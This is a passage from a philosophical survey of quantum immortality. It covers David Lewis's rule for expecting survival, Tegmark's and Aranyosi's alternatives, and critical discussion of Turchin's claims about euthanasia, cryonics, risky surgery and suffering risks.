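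Sebens gives an example that supports Papineau. A prisoner knows that a coin toss has sent her to one of two prisons with 100 cells each. Everybody is safe in one prison, but in the other, gas kills 99 of the 100 sleeping prisoners. If she wakes up, she should be about 99 per cent confident that she is in the safe prison. The deadly prison was also certain to have a survivor, but that doesn't make her own survival there any less surprising. Citing the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Sebens also warns that under the looser description practically every experiment would confirm Everett, because any long series of laboratory results is improbable if there is one world and certain to be seen by somebody if there are many.

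O'Brien replies by comparing Papineau's argument to an objection to the multiverse. Many physicists think that life would have been impossible if certain constants of nature had been slightly different. Some explain why our universe permits life by supposing that there are many universes with different constants, and that observers can only find themselves in those that allow life. The philosopher Roger White objected in 2000 that other universes don't make it likelier that *this* one permits life. O'Brien points out that Papineau's argument has the same structure, so anyone who accepts it should reject the multiverse explanation too. Yet Papineau, Wallace and Carroll have all shown sympathy for explanations of that kind.

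Mallah thinks the two cases differ. A single universe would probably have had no observers, whereas the world has plenty of observers whatever happens to a few experimenters. Suppose 200 people out of ten billion try quantum suicide. About 100 survive if there is collapse, and exactly half of their weight survives if there isn't. Either way, the chance of being a survivor is about 100 in ten billion, so surviving is not evidence for either theory. Mallah makes an exception for someone who is the only observer that ever existed. His calculation treats each person as a random draw from all observers, and Baxter notes that the physics contains no rule for such a draw.

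O'Brien has a better answer to the worry about laboratory experiments. When a physicist sees "up", she learns something, because she might have been the observer who saw "down". After an instantly fatal experiment nobody is on the other branch, so when she learns that she is the survivor, she learns only that there is a survivor. Ordinary results would then favour neither theory, while survival would favour Everett. This reasoning works only if death is immediate, as in vacuum decay. If the victims live on for even a moment after branching, the survivor might have been one of them, and both theories again make her survival equally improbable. David Lewis's own example involves this slower kind of death, so even on O'Brien's reasoning, someone who survived it would have no good evidence against collapse.

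## What survival would be like, and what has been inferred about suffering

If David Lewis was right to leave out the branches on which a person has no successor, her prospects depend on how people lose consciousness, age and recover, which are largely medical matters. Lewis closed by telling his audience, in words that Bruce quotes, to expect "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death". He compared them to the Struldbruggs in *Gulliver's Travels*, who never die but keep getting older and more infirm. Several writers accept his rule, at least for the sake of argument, but deny that it implies such a fate.

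### Fading by degrees

In Tegmark's experiment, the gun kills a healthy observer almost instantly. After popular articles about the experiment brought him a lot of letters, Tegmark posted three conditions that a successful version must meet. The random event must be quantum, so that both outcomes occur. The observer must die, or at least lose consciousness, before she can become aware of the result. And the device must be virtually certain to kill her rather than injure her.

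Ordinary accidents can meet the first condition, because they can turn out differently on different branches. Bruce points out that chaotic systems magnify quantum differences, so a tiny change in the position of a distant electron soon alters how the balls fall in a lottery machine. But ordinary deaths usually fail one of the other two conditions. Someone with a failing heart often knows that she is ill, and many people survive heart attacks with lasting damage. Even a purpose-built device would probably fail the third condition. Bruce imagines one that kills its user unless she wins a lottery at odds of one in 100 million, and supposes that it has a 1 per cent chance of injuring her instead. Among the branches where she is alive, injured losers then outweigh unharmed winners by a million to one.

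Tegmark doesn't expect to live forever, because death is usually gradual. In a message Mallah quotes, he says his brain cells will probably give out little by little, so that he feels less and less self-aware and his final death is an anticlimax, "sort of like when an amoeba croaks". Bruce reports a similar argument by David Wallace about space. Consciousness depends on a large group of neurons, so the left half of a brain can continue on a branch where a truck has just crushed the right half, and so can a cluster of a thousand neurons. The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Cosmological Koans* that if consciousness were all or nothing, the reasoning behind quantum suicide would also imply that nobody could fall asleep or go under an anaesthetic. He thinks a dying person is more likely to slip into a dim state than to stay fully awake by some extraordinary accident.

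This matters under Lewis's rule because a drowsy or confused successor is still a successor. At each stage, someone who follows the rule should count the branches on which she has faded a little, and these carry nearly all the weight. Mallah objects that the fading patient has no effect on the branches where fully conscious copies live on. That is true, but Lewis's rule divides expectation among all the successors, so the many faint ones reduce the share that goes to the few alert ones.

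The difficulty arises if there is a least degree of awareness. A person who has reached it can only keep it, lose it or recover, and under Lewis's rule she should disregard the branches on which she loses it. So she should expect to stay barely aware, with some chance of recovery. Tegmark and Wallace could avoid this conclusion if awareness could keep shrinking without reaching a minimum, but that is hard to believe because a brain has a finite number of neurons. Their picture is still an improvement on Lewis's, because a survivor who is barely aware of anything can hardly be in torment.

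### Aranyosi's two alternatives

Aranyosi accepts that survival is certain but argues that Lewis should also have left out the branches in which the patient is unconscious, because a person expects experience and an unconscious patient has none. Turchin (2018), in *Forever and Again*, quotes Aranyosi's reason, that the prospect requires "consciousness, not life as such". The relevant branching therefore happens just before the patient would lose consciousness, whereas Lewis placed it just before she would die.

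The change makes a large difference to someone who steps in front of a car. Lewis would have her compare all the branches on which she survives, and on most of those she is badly hurt. But a collision that nearly kills a person usually knocks her out. If she also leaves out the branches on which she is unconscious, then on most of the rest the car misses her or barely touches her. Aranyosi's "comforting corollary" is that she should expect always to avoid grave danger by luck, and so rarely to fall gravely ill.

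His other alternative, "Momentary Life", relies on facts about brain damage. The more damage a brain suffers, he says, the less its owner can suffer. Patients who emerge from a coma or a vegetative state have amnesia, and those in a minimally conscious state have shown no memory beyond recalling their own names. So a person who does not avoid serious injury should expect to live forever, almost entirely unconscious, with extremely brief moments of possibly painful awareness that she then forgets. Aranyosi does not claim to know which of the two alternatives has more intensity, only that together they have most of it.

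Some invented weights show how his reckoning differs from Lewis's.

| Outcome of one danger | Original weight | Leaving out death | Leaving out death and unconsciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0.5 | left out | left out |
| Alive but unconscious | 0.39 | 0.78 | left out |
| Conscious and suffering | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Well | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.91 |

If only the conscious branches count, she should be about 91 per cent confident of being well. Her expectation of suffering also rises, from 2 to 9 per cent, because Aranyosi excludes the unconscious branches, which made up most of Lewis's total.

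The result depends on conscious suffering being rare to begin with. Turchin objects that cancer, paralysis, depression and locked-in syndrome (in which a patient is awake but almost completely paralyzed) can last a long time without affecting consciousness. For an illness that left equal weights of people suffering and people well, Aranyosi's method would give even odds of suffering.

General anaesthetics cause a further problem. If a patient leaves out every branch on which she is unconscious, she should expect to stay awake through her operation, which is absurd. Aranyosi could reply that her experiences after waking count, but then so do those of other unconscious patients who wake. Suppose a tenth of the 0.39 belongs to patients who eventually wake in lasting pain, and the rest never wake. The weight of suffering then rises from 0.01 to 0.049, and the expectation of being well falls from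 91 to 67 per cent. His point about amnesia helps only a little, because someone who has forgotten her accident can still be in pain.

### What lasts longest

A single danger is a poor test of a prediction about endless life, because as people age they come through well on fewer branches. Suppose that the weight for being well halves with each decade that the person in the example ages, while the weight for conscious suffering stays at 0.01. Her expectation of being well is then 56 per cent after three decades, 38 per cent after four and about 1 per cent after ten. On these assumptions, the comforting corollary holds for the young but not for the very old.

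But suffering people die too, and over a long enough time the outcome depends on which kind of survivor dies off most slowly. If two kinds of survivor start with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and survive each year with probabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, the ratio of their weights after *t* years is

(*w*₁/*w*₂) × (*r*₁/*r*₂)ᵗ

The second factor always eventually outweighs the first. A kind of survivor that starts out a million times rarer than another, but has a 90% chance of surviving each year instead of 50%, becomes the more common of the two within 24 years.

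The physicist David Deutsch gave a similar reason for not sharing Lewis's fear. He said at a seminar Bruce attended that on the vast majority of branches where he lives for a very long time, advances in medicine will have kept him reasonably healthy. Turchin's figures for old age support this. About half of centenarians die within a year, and nobody on record has lived past 122. If that rate held, about one centenarian in a trillion would reach 140. If somebody discovered a treatment that stops ageing on branches with one millionth of the total weight, then by the age of 140, treated survivors would outweigh untreated ones by about a million to one.

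Bruce is "not entirely reassured", because medicine already keeps many people alive after their lives have stopped being worth living. His worry is reasonable, since the formula favours whatever lasts, and a miserable patient on a very reliable machine could last as long as a healthy one. Turchin expects that once ordinary survival becomes improbable enough, strange kinds of survival will take over, such as revival by a superintelligent AI or waking up in a simulation. Nobody knows how durable or pleasant any of these states would be. Aranyosi's medical evidence can't settle this, because doctors have observed the patients for years rather than millennia.

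### Closest continuers and distant duplicates

Lenart (2019), in *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty*, seeks reassurance in a theory of personal identity rather than in medicine. Lenart combines Lewis's view that persons are extended through time with Robert Nozick's "closest continuer" theory, on which a later person is you only if she continues you more closely than any rival does. Lenart concludes that most people can exclude the miserable eternal existence from their histories, and that they had only an infinitesimal expectation of it anyway. This would change whose misery it is, but the survivor on the bad branch would still be in pain and seem to remember being the person who entered the danger.

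A parallel argument does not depend on Everett's interpretation. In *Boltzmannian Immortality*, Loew starts from statistical mechanics, in which disorder almost always increases but has a tiny chance of decreasing. If the universe lasts forever, random fluctuations will almost surely produce an exact duplicate of you as you were near the end of your life, alive and with a working brain. On some theories of survival, you survive as that duplicate because its psychology perfectly matches yours. Other theories also require your present mental states to cause the duplicate's. Loew argues that they probably would, because the fluctuation is so sensitive that any difference in your mind now would have prevented it. He concludes that if people can survive death, they almost surely do.

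Loew calls this good news and mentions Lewis's lecture in a footnote as a parallel. But Loew's duplicates would have the same bodies that were about to die. Anyone who accepts his premises also can't rely on the collapse of quantum states to rule out an afterlife.

### Nobody is a thousand years old

If people live forever, it may seem odd that they all find themselves at ordinary ages. Tegmark wrote that if the argument for immortality had no flaw, he should expect to be "the oldest guy on the planet". Mallah argues more generally that a normal lifespan is an infinitely small part of an endless life, so the probability of finding oneself within it is zero for someone who is immortal and one for someone who isn't. A person who finds herself at an ordinary age should therefore conclude that she isn't immortal.

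The usual reply to Mallah's argument is that anyone who lives a very long time must first be young. A woman who will live for ten thousand years is still 40 for one of them, and if she uses the argument that year, she will get the wrong answer. Mallah accepts this but says such mistakes make up a vanishingly small share of all observations. He compares them to drawing a random number between 0 and 10 and getting exactly π, which is possible but has a probability of zero.

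His comparison assumes that a person's present age is like a random draw from all the ages she will ever be. But she will experience each age in turn rather than drawing one at random. Lewis's rule is about what to expect next, so at 40 she should expect to be 41, and the rule gives her no reason to expect to be a thousand already.

Mallah's argument also requires the later years to carry infinite weight. A contributor to the forum discussion *What does Everett Immortality look like in the long term?* distinguishes reaching a state in which one is guaranteed to live forever from always having some branch on which one survives. Lewis needed only the second. Suppose a person's weight stays at 1 for 80 years and then halves every year. If each later year is counted at its starting weight, the later years add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two years in all. About 98 per cent of her weighted lifetime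 is then in the first 80 years, even though she always survives on some branch. Mallah allows for such a tail but says it is not immortality "in any meaningful sense", and by his way of counting he is right. Lewis would reply that the person on the surviving branch does not feel her weight shrinking.

### Turchin on euthanasia and cryonics

Turchin, who works for the Science for Life Extension Foundation, draws practical conclusions from Lewis's prediction. He defends a broader idea, "multiverse immortality", which has two requirements. The universe must be large or varied enough to contain a surviving copy of everyone who dies, and that copy's survival must count as one's own under the correct theory of identity. Everett's branches are one way to meet the first requirement. Turchin gives the idea a probability of 0.5, though he admits his numerical estimates are arbitrary. He writes that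 if it is true and no technology offers a way out, everyone will experience a "personal hell".

He regards this as one of the strongest arguments against suicide, since a person who attempted it could expect only to survive with injuries and more suffering. He argues that euthanasia, too, would always fail from the patient's point of view. He proposes replacing it with "cryothanasia", in which doctors freeze the patient after a voluntary death in the hope that someone can later revive and cure her.

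Turchin uses a calculation to argue for freezing, or cryonics. He supposes that cryonics has a 0.1 per cent chance of working, and that a person's natural chance of living until 2100 is one in a million. Cryonics then accounts for nearly all the branches on which she is alive in 2100. If multiverse immortality is true, Turchin says, she is certain to be on one of those branches. He gives the theory a 50 per cent chance of being true, so her chance of a successful revival rises from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent.

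These conclusions depend on much more than Everett's theory. The patient has to leave out the branches on which she dies, and a revived or faintly surviving copy has to count as her. The claim about euthanasia also requires the survivors to be mostly conscious and in pain, which Aranyosi disputes. The claim about cryonics requires the people who revive the patient to be kind. Turchin warns that an AI that tortures people forever could be among the likelier ways of surviving almost eternally in human form, and his calculation would raise the expectation of that outcome along with the good ones. The 50 per cent figure is also a conditional probability, like a surgeon's statistics about only the patients who survived, and cryonics still works on only 0.1 per cent of the original weight.

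The choice of rule can affect medical decisions. Turchin says a cancer patient who believes in multiverse immortality should rationally prefer risky surgery to long chemotherapy, because she will observe only the outcomes she survives. But surgery can also leave people alive and damaged, the outcome he fears most. By the ordinary intensity rule, choosing the more dangerous treatment could also shorten her life by years.

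Turchin and Miller (2025) apply quantum immortality to people who think that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. If such a person is sure she will survive, she must expect either that she was wrong about the danger or that humanity will be extremely lucky. In *Quantum Immortality*, an online version of the argument, Miller and Turchin compare this to a night she survives only if she has guessed a digit of π correctly or seven coins all land heads. By ordinary reasoning, if she survives, a correct guess is the more likely explanation, because it had a 10 per cent chance and the coins had a 1 in 128 chance. But it seems absurd that she could become confident about a digit of π just by expecting to survive. Every solution they consider has a drawback, and they concede that even their more hopeful version of quantum immortality does not rule out worlds of terrible suffering.

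### One endless life and suffering on a vast scale

Turchin classes quantum immortality as an "s-risk", or suffering risk. Max Daniel introduced the term in 2017 for risks of "suffering on an astronomical scale", far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. It usually refers to futures with vast numbers of suffering beings, whereas Lewis discussed what one person should expect for herself. Turchin, who cites both, connects the two by arguing that a single life of endless suffering would eventually contain more suffering than Earth's whole history. Daniel's definition doesn't depend on Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics or on Lewis's rule, so a person can worry about s-risks while rejecting both.

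Whether Lewis's prediction belongs in the same class depends on how one counts a terrible outcome of tiny weight. Suppose a danger leaves someone in agony on one millionth of the weight and dead on the rest, and her surviving weight then halves every year. By the ordinary intensity rule, her future contains two millionths of a year of agony, or about a minute. Someone who believes in collapse would get the same figure by multiplying the possible years of agony by their chances. The total across everyone who has ever died would be larger, but no larger than the expected total in a single world with the same chances.

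Lewis's rule restores the weight of her survival to 1 each year, so the sum becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit. The sum would still be infinite if the rule gave her only a 10 per cent expectation of agony each year. The infinite suffering in Turchin's argument therefore comes from renormalising the weights, because the faint branches alone would not produce it.

The ordinary weighted sum of suffering stays small only because the weight of the branches where the person survives keeps falling. If a machine could keep her in agony forever with no risk of breaking down, that weight would level off at some fixed value. Even if that value were one in a million, the sum would be infinite. People who believe in collapse get the same sum, because they give that future a one-in-a-million chance.
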